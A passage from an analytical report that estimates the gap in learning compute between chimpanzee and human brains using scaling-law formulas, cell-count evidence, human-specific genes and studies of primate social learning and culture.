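Davidson and Houlden apply the formula only to humans. The calculation for a chimpanzee is this report's own illustration. It gives the chimpanzee 3e13 synapses, a little under a third of the human number, and 4e8 data points, which at one per second is just under 13 years. With the rounded 2022 coefficients, the reducible losses are:

Chimpanzee: 406.4/(3e13)^0.34 + 410.7/(4e8)^0.28 = 0.011 + 1.603 = 1.614

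H: 406.4/(1e14)^0.34 + 410.7/(1e9)^0.28 = 0.007 + 1.240 = 1.247

A difference in loss is not yet a difference in effective compute. To convert it, we can ask how much compute two well-balanced networks would need to reach these losses. In compute-optimal runs, reducible loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.1535 here. The gap is therefore:

log₁₀(1.614/1.247) ÷ 0.1535 ≈ 0.73 OOMs

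That is a factor of about 5.4. With the 2024 coefficients, the losses are 1.50 and 1.07, and the gap is 0.82 OOMs, or a factor of 6.6.

The networks behind the second figure show where it comes from. The one that matches the chimpanzee has about 110 million parameters and sees 2.8 billion tokens. The one that matches the human has about 290 million and sees 7 billion. The human has 2.5 times the chimpanzee's data, and a balanced network that makes use of 2.5 times the data also needs to be about 2.5 times as large. The data ratio is in effect squared. As a shortcut:

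gap ≈ (1 + β/α) × log₁₀(data ratio)

Brain size doesn't appear in the shortcut because it contributes almost nothing. If both species had 1e9 data points, the larger human brain would lower the reducible loss only from 1.251 to 1.247. This is equivalent to about 2% more compute (0.01 OOMs).

Learning time therefore matters even more here than in Cannell's formula. The illustration also inflates the gap by treating the species differently, stopping the chimpanzee's learning at about age 13 and the human's at about 30. The next table keeps the same two brains and varies only how much longer the human learns.

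| Human learning time ÷ chimpanzee learning time | Size × time (OOMs) | Formula, 2022 coefficients (OOMs) | Formula, 2024 coefficients (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (adulthood at 18 against 12) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 2 (Cannell's factor for neoteny) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 (the illustration) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 5 (myelination until 25 against 5) | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.43 |

If learning ends at adulthood in both species, the gap is only a little over twofold. If it ends when myelination does, the gap is larger than the one found by multiplying size by time, because the formula squares the difference in data.

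### Newer fits

Adding the size and data terms together assumes that each has the same effect whatever the value of the other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two sets of training runs, 404 from another group and 134 of their own. They found that increasing size and data together reduces loss by more than the additive formula allows. Its errors were largest for networks with very unbalanced size and data, which is a bad sign for applying it to brains. They propose a formula with one extra exponent, k:

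L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla formula. On their main data, k comes out between 0.31 and 0.45, but on the original Chinchilla measurements it is much closer to 1.

The new exponent, k, has little direct effect on the chimpanzee comparison. Two learners have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, whatever the value of k, so k drops out when losses are converted into compute. But the other coefficients also change, so the table below repeats both calculations with each fit. These calculations are again this report's own.

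| Fit | Chimpanzee–human gap (OOMs) | Saving from training the human brain's equivalent optimally (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 original, rounded | 0.73 | 4.7 |
| 2024 refit | 0.82 | 4.7 |
| 2026 additive formula, other group's runs | 0.76 | 5.0 |
| 2026 formula with k, other group's runs | 0.88 | 5.5 |
| 2026 additive formula, own runs | 0.76 | 4.4 |
| 2026 formula with k, own runs | 0.74 | 5.5 |

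The gap is stable because it depends almost entirely on the ratio of β to α, which stays between about 0.8 and 1.2. The second column varies by more than a factor of 10. All six fits come from language models, so their agreement is little evidence about whether brains follow the same law.

### Does brain size really add nothing?

There are good reasons to think that either brains don't follow the formula or one data point per second is far too low a count. If a human kept the same 1e9 data points but had only 1e11 synapses, the formula would put the loss of effective compute at 0.14 OOMs, a factor of 1.4. In Cannell's table, a brain with that many synapses would fall between a lizard's and a cat's. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection is unlikely to have favored a thousand times more of it for so small a gain. Isler and van Schaik also report that larger-brained primates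 do better on cognitive tests, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) explores the first possibility, proposing that brains are oversized for their data and learn in large, rough steps from small, varied samples. Such a network would perform poorly for most of its training and memorise little, but would eventually generalise well. Extra size would then be useful even with no extra data, and the formula would understate what a larger brain contributes. The essay suggests training networks with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps to test this. It is openly speculative, and its author rates the idea "unlikely".

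### What counts as a data point

Cannell's own counts are very different. He puts the human brain's capacity at about 1e15 bits and its lifetime data at about 1e16 bits. Over 1e9 seconds, the data comes to ten million bits per second, rather than one data point per second. Scaling both counts down for the chimpanzee as before gives 3e14 bits of capacity and 4e15 bits of data.

Using these numbers as the formula's parameters and tokens gives a gap of 0.81 OOMs with the 2022 coefficients and 0.92 with the refit. These gaps are only slightly larger than before, but brain size now accounts for much more of the total. With equal data, the larger brain gives a gap of 0.26 OOMs with the 2022 coefficients and 0.56 with the refit.

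Measuring the same data in smaller units shouldn't change any prediction, since a new fit would adjust the coefficients to compensate. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this with model size when they multiplied every parameter count by the same constant, which changed the coefficient A but left the exponents about the same. Cannell's count therefore matters only if a second of experience teaches a brain as much as ten million tokens of text would teach a language model.

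That is hard to accept. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that the raw rate of sensory input is meaningless because most of it is repetitive and predictable, as when someone sits looking at a screen. Attempts to measure the information in an image usually find the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. The essay adds that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, which would be surprising if the volume of sensory data mattered so much.

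A middle case might be 300 tokens per second, roughly the number in one simple image. The table compares the three counts using the 2024 coefficients and a human learning time 2.5 times the chimpanzee's.

| Count | Gap (OOMs) | Gap from brain size alone (OOMs) | Saving from training the human brain's equivalent optimally (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 data point per second | 0.82 | 0.01 | 4.7 |
| 300 tokens per second | 0.83 | 0.06 | 2.2 |
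| Cannell's bits | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.0 |

With Cannell's counts, the human brain is almost perfectly balanced and the saving disappears. The 2022 coefficients leave a saving of 0.5 OOMs. The claim that the human brain is badly undertrained therefore depends heavily on how much data a second of experience counts as.

The total gap changes little in this table because the human advantages in size and data are similar, at 3.3 and 2.5 times, so it makes little difference which of them limits learning. This matters more if humans learn for only 1.5 times as long as chimpanzees. The gap is then 0.37 OOMs at one data point per second but 0.71 OOMs with Cannell's bits.

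Reusing experience would also raise the count. The Chinchilla formula assumes that a network is trained on each token once. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends it to repeated, paraphrased and synthetic text by counting each such token as some fraction of a fresh one. People arguably do something similar when they go over a conversation in their head, which would make the brain less short of data than its age in seconds suggests. If chimpanzees reuse their experience as much as we do and gain as much from it, the total gap would barely change. If humans get more out of each experience, the gap would be larger than in any of these calculations.

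## Whether human brains also learn more efficiently

The estimates from brain size, learning time and scaling laws assume that humans and chimpanzees learn with nearly the same efficiency. Cannell's "bit" for architecture was a factor of only about 1.7, and the scaling-law calculation included no such factor. Any difference in efficiency multiplies the gap. If a human brain learned three times as much from the same number of operations, a tenfold gap would become thirtyfold.

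### A large primate brain

The main evidence for sameness comes from counting cells. Older counting methods worked well only in small, uniform regions of the brain. Herculano-Houzel explains in Scientific American that each brain cell has one nucleus, so cells can be counted by counting nuclei. Her laboratory's method breaks brain tissue down into a liquid full of loose nuclei. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) applied it to human brains, using a label called NeuN to tell the nuclei of neurons from those of other cells.

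Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, used such counts to work out how brain mass (M) grows with the number of neurons (N):

Rodents: M ∝ N^1.55

Primates: M ∝ N^1.06

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. The primate rule, fitted without human data, predicts 93 billion neurons for a brain of 1.5 kg. Azevedo's team found 86 billion in humans. A rodent brain of that mass would have about 12 billion. The human cortex fits the rule less well, with 16 billion neurons instead of a predicted 25 billion, but a shortfall is no reason to think that it has unusually many neurons.

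The rule came from monkeys and other smaller primates, so applying it to chimpanzees is an extrapolation, though one with some support. Herculano-Houzel reports that cell counts from the cerebellum of orangutans and one gorilla correctly predicted the sizes of their cerebellum and cortex. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* cites a later result that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, roughly the ratio of their brain sizes.

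Human brain proportions also look ordinary. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, humans have the ratio of cortical neurons to other neurons expected of a primate, and some other primates have a higher ratio. *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species* suggests that humans may just be at the far end of trends that run through all primates, although it uses a single specimen for most species and does not rule out that some human specialisations matter.

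Cannell also argues that too little time has passed since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees for anything new to evolve in the brain, so evolution mostly adjusted a few settings, chiefly size and the length of training. Schoenemann (2010), in *The Meaning of Brain Size*, estimates from fossils that brain volume grew about threefold over 3 million years, so there was enough time for large changes in size. But Cannell's argument doesn't rule out small changes with large effects. For example, a gene can duplicate in a single generation, even if the copy takes much longer to spread.

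A more basic limitation of cell counts is that they describe what a brain is made of, not how it learns. Counting transistors would not have revealed the 44-fold reduction since AlexNet in the compute needed for the same performance, because it came from better software. Herculano-Houzel herself says that features of the brain's organization, such as the relative sizes of cortical areas, probably contribute to human cognition alongside the number of neurons. She also warns that three times the neurons need not mean three times the ability. Neurons work in combination, so ability might rise much faster than their number, or jump once the number passes some threshold. Having more neurons would then make learning more efficient, so the terms for capacity and efficiency would not be independent.

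In a published discussion with Yudkowsky, a fellow researcher on AI risk, Carl Shulman reads the cell counts as some evidence that primates gained better "hardware" rather than better "software". But he also cites a genetic correlation of only 0.24 between brain volume and cognitive function in humans, so most of the genetic influence on ability must work through something other than brain volume. His candidates include attention, curiosity and the length of childhood. Herculano-Houzel cautions that differences among people may not have the same causes as differences between species, so the correlation is weak evidence about chimpanzees.

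### Information capacity and speed of learning

Cantlon and Piantadosi make the most developed argument that a quantitative change, an increase in information capacity, could explain human abilities. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a brain can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They reject theories that credit human intelligence to one special adaptation, such as grammar or an understanding of other minds, because apes partly succeed in each of these areas and humans do better than apes on simple tasks that need none of them.

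A computer model shows how more capacity could lead to new abilities. The model looks for the shortest program that would generate a sequence. A learner that can hold only AB or ABA in memory cannot notice the repetition in ABAB. Below about four or five items, the shortest program is usually no shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner can only memorise. With a little more memory, the learner can find a rule and apply it to new cases. Two animals could therefore run the same learning process on the same experience, and only the one with more memory would learn the rule.

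Their biological explanation is less convincing. They attribute the extra capacity to a higher density of neurons in the human cortex, but Herculano-Houzel found no systematic change in density with brain size among primates. From her figures, the human cortex has about 13 million neurons per gram, compared with about 18 million predicted for a primate brain of that size. A larger total number of neurons would fit the evidence better, but the size factor already includes that.

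Cantlon and Piantadosi also collect the closest data there are to a comparison of learning efficiency. In an oddity task, an animal sees three objects and finds food under the one that differs from the other two. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five took 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds took 96. Cantlon and Piantadosi say the younger children needed a fifth as many trials as the chimpanzees, but their numbers give about an eleventh, and about one twenty-third for the six-year-olds.

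Adding this elevenfold advantage to the gap as a separate factor would be a mistake, because the advantage could result from differences in size and data that other terms already count. A four-year-old comes to the experiment with a larger brain and years of experience, including experience of language. The trials are like a short round of extra training for an already trained network, and a better-trained network would need fewer of them. Schoenemann supports this reading for a similar task, in which animals learn to choose the rewarded object from one new pair after another. How quickly a species learns the task follows its absolute brain size more closely than its brain size relative to its body.

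Brain size alone may not explain the children's lead, though. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives a brain mass of about 400 g for chimpanzees and 70 to 80 g for rhesus monkeys. If the monkeys in the oddity task were rhesus monkeys, the chimpanzees' brains were five times as large as theirs, yet the monkeys needed only 1.6 times as many trials. Human brains are three times as large as chimpanzees', but the chimpanzees needed eleven times as many trials as the children. Something else probably helped the children, perhaps a more efficient brain, a threshold effect of the kind Herculano-Houzel describes, or knowing the words "same" and "different". Chimpanzees that have learned symbols for those two ideas reason better about relations, which suggests that words account for part of the children's lead.

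One study came closer to giving both species the same experience. Researchers trained a child and a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee, from the age of three months to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand spoken language. Over nine months of testing at around the age of two, the child's utterances grew from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units on average, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced, but struggled with requests that involved two objects. The child learned more from similar data, but the study had only one subject from each species, and their brains differed greatly in size, so we can't tell how much of the child's advantage came from more efficient learning.

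Some researchers think human learning differs in kind from that of other primates. *Why language really is not a communication system* contrasts monkeys, which usually need thousands of trials to learn to sort images into categories, with young children, who can pick up a new concept and its word at once. It argues that language probably doesn't explain all of this difference. Another experiment that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe points to a possible built-in bias. After learning sequences of symbols, American adults and children and Indigenous Amazonian adults all tended to treat new sequences as nested structures, whereas macaques did so only after additional training. A bias towards the right kind of pattern would make a learner more efficient. But children with better working memory showed the bias more strongly, so it may be another effect of capacity.

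### Genes that only humans have

Several genes duplicated in the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line, and some of the copies affect the brain. Two of them, *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL*, act early in development. According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*, they increase self-renewal in the cells that produce cortical neurons, which leads to more neurons. This helps explain how the human brain became larger, but the size factor already includes that increase.

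A third gene, *SRGAP2C*, is a better candidate for a change in learning because it affects synapses. It is a partial copy of an older gene, and its protein blocks the older gene's protein. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that this makes synapses mature more slowly and increases their density. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* reports that monkeys given the gene had slower synapse maturation, later myelination and more neurons in the deep layers of the cortex. Their hands also became more flexible, but that measures motor skill rather than how fast they learned it.

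The gap already includes most of these effects. Cannell's factor of two for learning time accounts for slower maturation, or neoteny, and extra neurons and synapses add to capacity. Sherwood and colleagues found that humans generally have no more synapses per neuron than their brain size would predict, so if *SRGAP2C* raises the number of synapses in people, it may be part of how a primate brain grows to human size. Counting the gene as a separate efficiency gain could then count the same advantage twice.

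Evidence from human tissue is more limited. *Mapping the technology–demand interface*, a recent review of organoids (small clumps of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory), cites a report that suppressing *SRGAP2C* reduced spine density and the frequency of signals between neurons, which fits the idea that the gene adds synapses. The monkey experiment is better evidence, because the review gets many of its organoid results second-hand and also describes the gene as promoting spine maturation, the opposite of what the other two sources report.

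### Neurons and wiring

Researchers can record from living human neurons in healthy tissue that surgeons sometimes remove to reach a deeper part of the brain when treating epilepsy. *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons* reports that neurons from the upper layers of the human temporal cortex have about half the usual membrane capacitance, so changing the voltage across a given area of membrane takes about half as much charge. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a recent review, puts the total length of the dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals) at 11.6 mm for similar human neurons and 5.5 mm for those of rodents. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) discusses the first recordings from human dendrites, which showed fast electrical spikes in the branches. If each branch can do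 some processing of its own, a human neuron might do more computation than its synapse count suggests.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. *Vulnerability of Human Cerebellar Neurons to Degeneration in Ataxia-Causing Channelopathies* concludes from such recordings that human neurons are not just enlarged versions of those in other mammals, and cites a comparison of several species in which human cells departed from a pattern the others shared. *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types* attributes many of the electrical differences between human and rodent neurons to the longer dendrites of human neurons. Signals fade as they travel along a dendrite, and *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells* cites evidence that human neurons amplify incoming signals to compensate. On that view, some of the unusual features only allow a large neuron to work as well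 as a small one. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* adds that the response to a signal from a single neuron is fairly similar across species.

Most of these comparisons are with mice and rats, so they are weak evidence about chimpanzees. According to Herculano-Houzel's 2013 chapter, rodents, primates and insectivores span about 90 million years of evolution. A feature that humans have and mice lack could have appeared at any point in that time, and chimpanzees would share it unless it appeared in the last six or seven million years. The recordings are also about how neurons process signals, which is mainly a question of capacity. To show that humans learn more efficiently, researchers would need to find that human synapses change in a better way in response to experience.

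Changes in wiring might also make human brains learn more efficiently. The anthropologist Ralph Holloway argues in *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* that reorganisation of the brain mattered at least as much as its growth. An example in the paper is a type of large, spindle-shaped neuron that is much more common in humans than in other apes, in areas linked to decisions under uncertainty. John Allman, who studies these cells, speculates that they help people react quickly in complex social situations, which is not the same as learning faster.

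Some rewiring also follows from size. In larger primate brains, a smaller share of cortical neurons sends fibres to distant regions. According to the 2013 chapter, the number that do so scales as N^0.841, where N is the number of cortical neurons. For a human cortex with 2.0 to 2.7 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, this implies a share 10 to 15% lower, with no special adaptation. Connections that evolved specifically for language could still make human learning more efficient, but perhaps only for language. Cantlon and Piantadosi say there is no good genetic evidence for dedicated language circuits. If such circuits exist, much of their value would depend on growing up among people who talk, which makes it hard to separate efficiency from data quality.

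### What a multiplier would do

No one has measured learning efficiency in terms of compute in both species, so any number for it is a judgement, including Cannell's "bit". The table gives this report's own calculations of how three possible values would change the raw gap, using both the one OOM figure and the range of 4.5 to 15 from brain size and learning time.

| Human efficiency advantage | Raw gap of 10 becomes | Raw gap of 4.5 to 15 becomes |
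|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 10 (1.0 OOMs) | 4.5 to 15 (0.7 to 1.2 OOMs) |
| 3 | 30 (1.5 OOMs) | 14 to 45 (1.1 to 1.7 OOMs) |
| 10 | 100 (2.0 OOMs) | 45 to 150 (1.7 to 2.2 OOMs) |

An efficiency factor between 1 and 3 seems easiest to defend. The cell counts and the human-specific genes mostly point to differences in brain size and learning time, but the oddity task leaves room for a difference in efficiency too. A factor of 10 would attribute nearly all of the children's advantage in that task to efficiency, and almost none to their larger brains, previous experience or knowledge of language.

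The table also assumes that the advantage applies to compute. Animal experiments count trials, so they measure data efficiency, which is not interchangeable with compute efficiency. At one data point per second, the scaling-law calculation in effect squares any advantage in data. With the 2024 coefficients, learning three times as much from each experience would add about 0.98 OOMs, nearly a factor of ten, and learning ten times as much would add about 2.05 OOMs. If that calculation applies to brains, a modest advantage in learning from experience could therefore outweigh everything in the size-and-time estimate.

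## Counting language and culture as training data

The last term in the gap is data quality. A young chimpanzee learns from its own experience and from watching the animals around it. A child also learns from sentences, and one sentence can pass on what took other people years to find out. A child who is told that a certain berry is poisonous learns from many earlier illnesses without getting sick. The choice of whether to count the compute other people used to discover this as part of the child's training can change the size of the gap more than any other choice.

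A child's raw compute includes only the child's own operations. Effective compute depends on performance, so the work of earlier generations counts only as far as it raises what the child can do. If a thousand people fell ill before a berry was known to be poisonous, but a child learning alone would have avoided it after one stomach ache, then the warning adds only as much effective compute as learning from that one stomach ache would have taken.

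When AI developers total a model's training compute, they leave out the thinking that went into writing the training text. The 3e23 FLOP for GPT-3 in Cannell's table, for example, covers only the calculations in the training run. Anyone who adds ancestors' compute to a child's total should also add the writers' compute to GPT-3's.

### One lifetime or a hundred billion

Cannell's lifetime total of 1e16 bits is mostly vision. Language is a tiny part of it. He assumes that a person has processed about 3e9 words by the age of 30, including inner monologue, and converts these to 6e9 tokens of ten bits each:

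6e10 bits ÷ 1e16 bits = 6e-6

Words make up about six millionths of the data, but a child who never encountered language would miss much more than that, so data volume understates how much language contributes to learning.

Cannell's explanation is that words are compressed experience. He estimates that everything humanity has experienced, thought or imagined, and then recorded, amounts to about 1e27 bits, and argues that a highly educated person in effect trains on a very compressed version of it. The data available to a person therefore grows with the human population, whereas an animal can learn only from its own lifetime, however many of its kind there are.

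He does not derive the 1e27 figure, but dividing it by 1e16 gives 1e11, or a hundred billion lifetimes. That is close to common estimates of how many people have ever lived. Many of them died as children, so the true total of human experience may be lower.

If we count only the data each learner takes in, a human gets 2.5 times as much as a chimpanzee, by the same scaling as before, and the gap stays near one OOM. Crediting the human with all 1e27 bits adds 11 OOMs to the data. Researchers have not agreed on a value between these extremes, partly because nobody knows how much of that experience survives compression. In a forum comment, Cannell used slightly lower figures, 1e15 bits for a lifetime and 1e26 for all human lives. He estimated that humanity's accumulated text and symbolic knowledge comes to about 1e12 bits, of which one person learns from about 1e10. If that text kept all the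 value of the experience behind it, and a person who took in 1% of the text got 1% of the value, the credit would be 1e24 bits, which is a billion lifetimes, or 9 OOMs. If a bit of text were worth no more than a bit of vision, the credit would be practically zero.

Much of human experience is also repetition. Millions of people have separately discovered that fire burns, and the later discoveries added little new information. If a hundred billion lives held only as much distinct information as a million (an invented figure), the maximum credit would fall from 11 OOMs to 6. Dividing the hundred billion lives among the people alive today would shrink the credit much further, to about 12 lifetimes each, or 1.1 OOMs. That is the wrong way to measure what a learner gains, because a fact one child learns is still available to the next, though it might be a fair way to divide up the effort of producing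 human culture.

The right credit also depends on the ability. Henrich and Tennie, in *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, give the example of snow houses, which Inuit foragers learn to build from one another. Lost Arctic explorers could not work out how to build them even when their survival depended on it. A lone learner might need many lifetimes to acquire that skill, but only an afternoon to learn that ice is slippery. The credit also depends on when the learner was born, because a child born before the invention of writing had much less recorded knowledge to inherit than a child born today. If ancestral experience counts in full, the gap has therefore widened greatly in the last few thousand years, even if neither species' brain has changed.

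Even the full 1e27 bits would not necessarily widen the gap by 11 OOMs, because a brain of fixed size can make only limited use of extra data. The table below gives this report's rough calculations of this limit, using the scaling-law formula and Cannell's counts of bits for both species. The calculations assume that the human experienced the inherited data directly and that the chimpanzee has one lifetime of data in every case.

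| Data credited to the human | Size × data (OOMs) | Formula, 2022 coefficients (OOMs) | Formula, 2024 coefficients (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime (1e16 bits) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A million lifetimes (1e22 bits) | 6.9 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| A hundred billion lifetimes (1e27 bits) | 11.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

With the 2024 coefficients, the human's size and data terms start equal, at 0.0029 each. Extra data can remove the data term but doesn't change the size term, so the gap stops growing at 2.6 OOMs. The earlier doubts about applying the formula to brains still apply, and a brain taking in ten million bits per second would need three trillion years to reach 1e27 bits. The exact ceilings mean little, but any learner with a fixed capacity probably has a ceiling of this kind.

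### The cultural intelligence hypothesis

The cultural intelligence hypothesis in psychology and anthropology holds that humans owe their abilities largely to one another. Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, popularised one form of it in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. In a review of the book, Jason Collins (2016) notes that chimpanzees often beat humans in tests of working memory and strategic play. For example, when ten digits flash briefly on a screen, a trained chimpanzee often remembers their order better than a person. Henrich attributes human success to people's exceptional ability to learn, especially from each other.

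On this view, much of what makes an adult clever comes from the group. Henrich and Tennie cite research linking the complexity of a society's tools to its size and its contact with other societies, which fits Cannell's claim that human data grows with population. Some writers on AI add that apes are a poor guide to AI progress because language models have had human text to learn from since the start.

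Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, put forward and tested a more specific version. They propose that humans have special social skills that appear early in childhood and let children absorb their group's knowledge, from which other human abilities then develop. On the rival theory, humans simply have more general intelligence, with better memory and faster learning of every kind, so young children should outdo apes at everything. If the cultural hypothesis is right, children at some age should be well ahead of apes on social tasks but only level with them on physical ones.

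The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old, with an average age of 10. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks involved keeping track of hidden rewards, comparing quantities, and understanding causes and tools. The social tasks involved copying a demonstrated solution, communicating about where a reward was, following someone's gaze, and recognising what a person had tried and failed to do.

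| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (understanding others' minds) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

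The averages combine tasks with very different results. On a task that required using a stick to reach a reward, chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. Children did better on the other three causality tasks, such as using a sound to infer where a reward was. Without the stick task, which had only one trial, the causality scores would be about 80% for children and 63% for chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example.

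The social difference also depends heavily on one task, social learning, which had only three trials but made up a third of the social score. On the other two social scales, children averaged about 69% and chimpanzees 49%, a clear lead but about half as large as the lead on all three. The two species were equal on one communication task, pointing to the cup that held a reward.

In this experiment, the children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks overall, did better on all three social scales, and were much younger on average. Henrich's comparison of infants and apes can sound more striking. One reader summarised it as showing that three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most tests and beat them only at social learning.

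### Objections to the comparison

The tie on physical tasks is harder to interpret because the average chimpanzee had lived four times as long as the children. In Cannell's formula, a brain three times as large that has learned for a quarter of the time has performed about three-quarters as many operations, or somewhat fewer here, since a toddler's brain is not fully grown. The formula would therefore predict roughly equal scores on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues take the tie as evidence against a human advantage in general intelligence, but a better general learner could also match the older chimpanzees at two and a half and pull ahead later.

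The formula doesn't explain why the children scored twice as high on the social tasks. Special social skills could explain it, but so could experience of language. Herrmann and colleagues chose children too young for school and writing, but the children had been talking for about a year. The experiment therefore compares children who already have some culture with apes who have much less.

The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in general learning. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found they performed much like apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. By Cannell's method, a chimpanzee's brain performs 55 to 85 times as many operations during learning as a raven's. If such tests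 show little difference between animals whose learning compute differs by nearly two OOMs, equal scores for children and chimpanzees are weak evidence that the gap is small. Guessing makes the problem worse, because participants could sometimes succeed by chance on 90% of the physical tasks but only 33% of the social ones.

The best-known dispute concerns the testers, who were all human. De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, argue that this put the apes at a disadvantage on the tasks where they did badly. The children had a parent with them and were instructed aloud by a member of their own species, while the apes were alone and confined and had to read the signals of another species.

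In its reply to the letter by de Waal and colleagues, Herrmann's team points out that most of these disadvantages would affect physical and social tasks alike, so they can't explain why the apes fell behind only on the social ones. The tester's species could explain it, but the children were shyer with strangers and new objects than the apes were, and shyness did not predict social scores in any species. The team also says that the one study to directly compare human and ape demonstrators found no difference.

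Henrich and Tennie describe a later copying experiment that avoids this problem by having each species watch a demonstrator of its own kind. Two-year-old children copied reliably, including on their first attempt. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans showed some copying in only one of two sets of tasks, and only when the researchers combined all their trials. The study had just 36 apes, but it makes it unlikely that human demonstrators explain the whole difference between children and apes.

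Chimpanzees may still understand other minds better than their scores suggest. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees look towards the place where someone wrongly believes an object is, even when they know it has moved. They also give information to group members who lack it.

How the apes grew up could also matter. Boesch argued in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007) that psychologists too often compare captive chimpanzees with white middle-class Western children and treat each group as typical of its species. He cites evidence that mental abilities vary between human populations and that poor captive conditions harm primates' development. Tomasello and Call (2008) reply that there is no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and that apes raised by humans seem to have more. They also say there is no evidence that very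 young Western children differ from others in basic abilities. Herrmann's apes lived in some of the richest surroundings available in captivity, so severe deprivation is unlikely to have caused their low scores, but this doesn't show how they would have done with a human upbringing.

### Apes with a human upbringing

Studies of apes raised by people come closest to an experiment that holds culture constant. Henrich and Tennie divide captive apes into four groups. Apes raised and trained extensively by people, such as the bonobo Kanzi, are generally the best at social learning and related skills such as pointing. Apes that had a lot of human contact but then lived with their own species rank second, and those in good zoos and sanctuaries rank third. Apes that suffered isolation or trauma do worst.

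Better data therefore improves what an ape learns, and part of the difference between a typical human and a typical chimpanzee comes from their surroundings. But the bonobo that trained on the same symbol keyboard as a human child still fell far behind the child in combining symbols. Chimpanzees trained in sign language can use a sign for the colour blue, which wild chimpanzees never do, but a vocabulary of signs is a small part of what a child gets from language.

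We can't quantify the data-quality term from these cases. Few apes have been raised this way, and the ones that become famous may be unusually able. An ape raised in the same surroundings as a child also doesn't get the same data. If the ape ignores most of what people say, or can't follow it, its useful experience is much poorer than the child's.

The opposite experiment would be to raise a child without culture. Herrmann and colleagues predict that such a child would develop few of the abilities we consider distinctively human. This test would be unethical, and cases of abandoned children are hard to interpret because those children also lacked care and company. Apes raised in isolation also do badly, so neglect alone can do a lot of damage.

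### Having culture and being able to absorb it

Chimpanzees also have traditions. Henrich and Tennie describe a comparison of nine wild populations that catalogued 69 behaviours, including several ways of cracking nuts and of fishing for insects with sticks. The researchers judged 39 of them probably cultural, after excluding those that were universal, very rare or easily explained by the local environment. Some of the remaining differences between populations could still be genetic or come from individual chimpanzees working out the behaviours for themselves.

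Human culture is also cumulative. Each generation adds to what it inherits, and eventually people have skills that no individual could have invented. This requires accurate copying. Henrich and Tennie argue that a little imitation often has the same effect as none, because skills die out if they are passed on too rarely. The social-learning scores from Herrmann's experiment can illustrate this, although they don't measure how well skills survive in the wild. Suppose five young animals watch each skilled adult. If 86% of them learn the skill, each adult passes it on to 4.3 of them on average. If 10% learn it, the average is 0.5, and the skill disappears unless others reinvent it. Cannell similarly compares the start of human culture to a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps going only above a certain threshold.

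Teaching can make learning more reliable, but three long-term studies of wild chimpanzees found little sign of teaching. Mothers let their young play with tools and steal food, but did not correct them, guide their hands or point things out. The one possible exception is that mothers with infants tended to catch army ants at safer but less productive sites, though this may have served to protect the infants or the mothers themselves rather than to teach.

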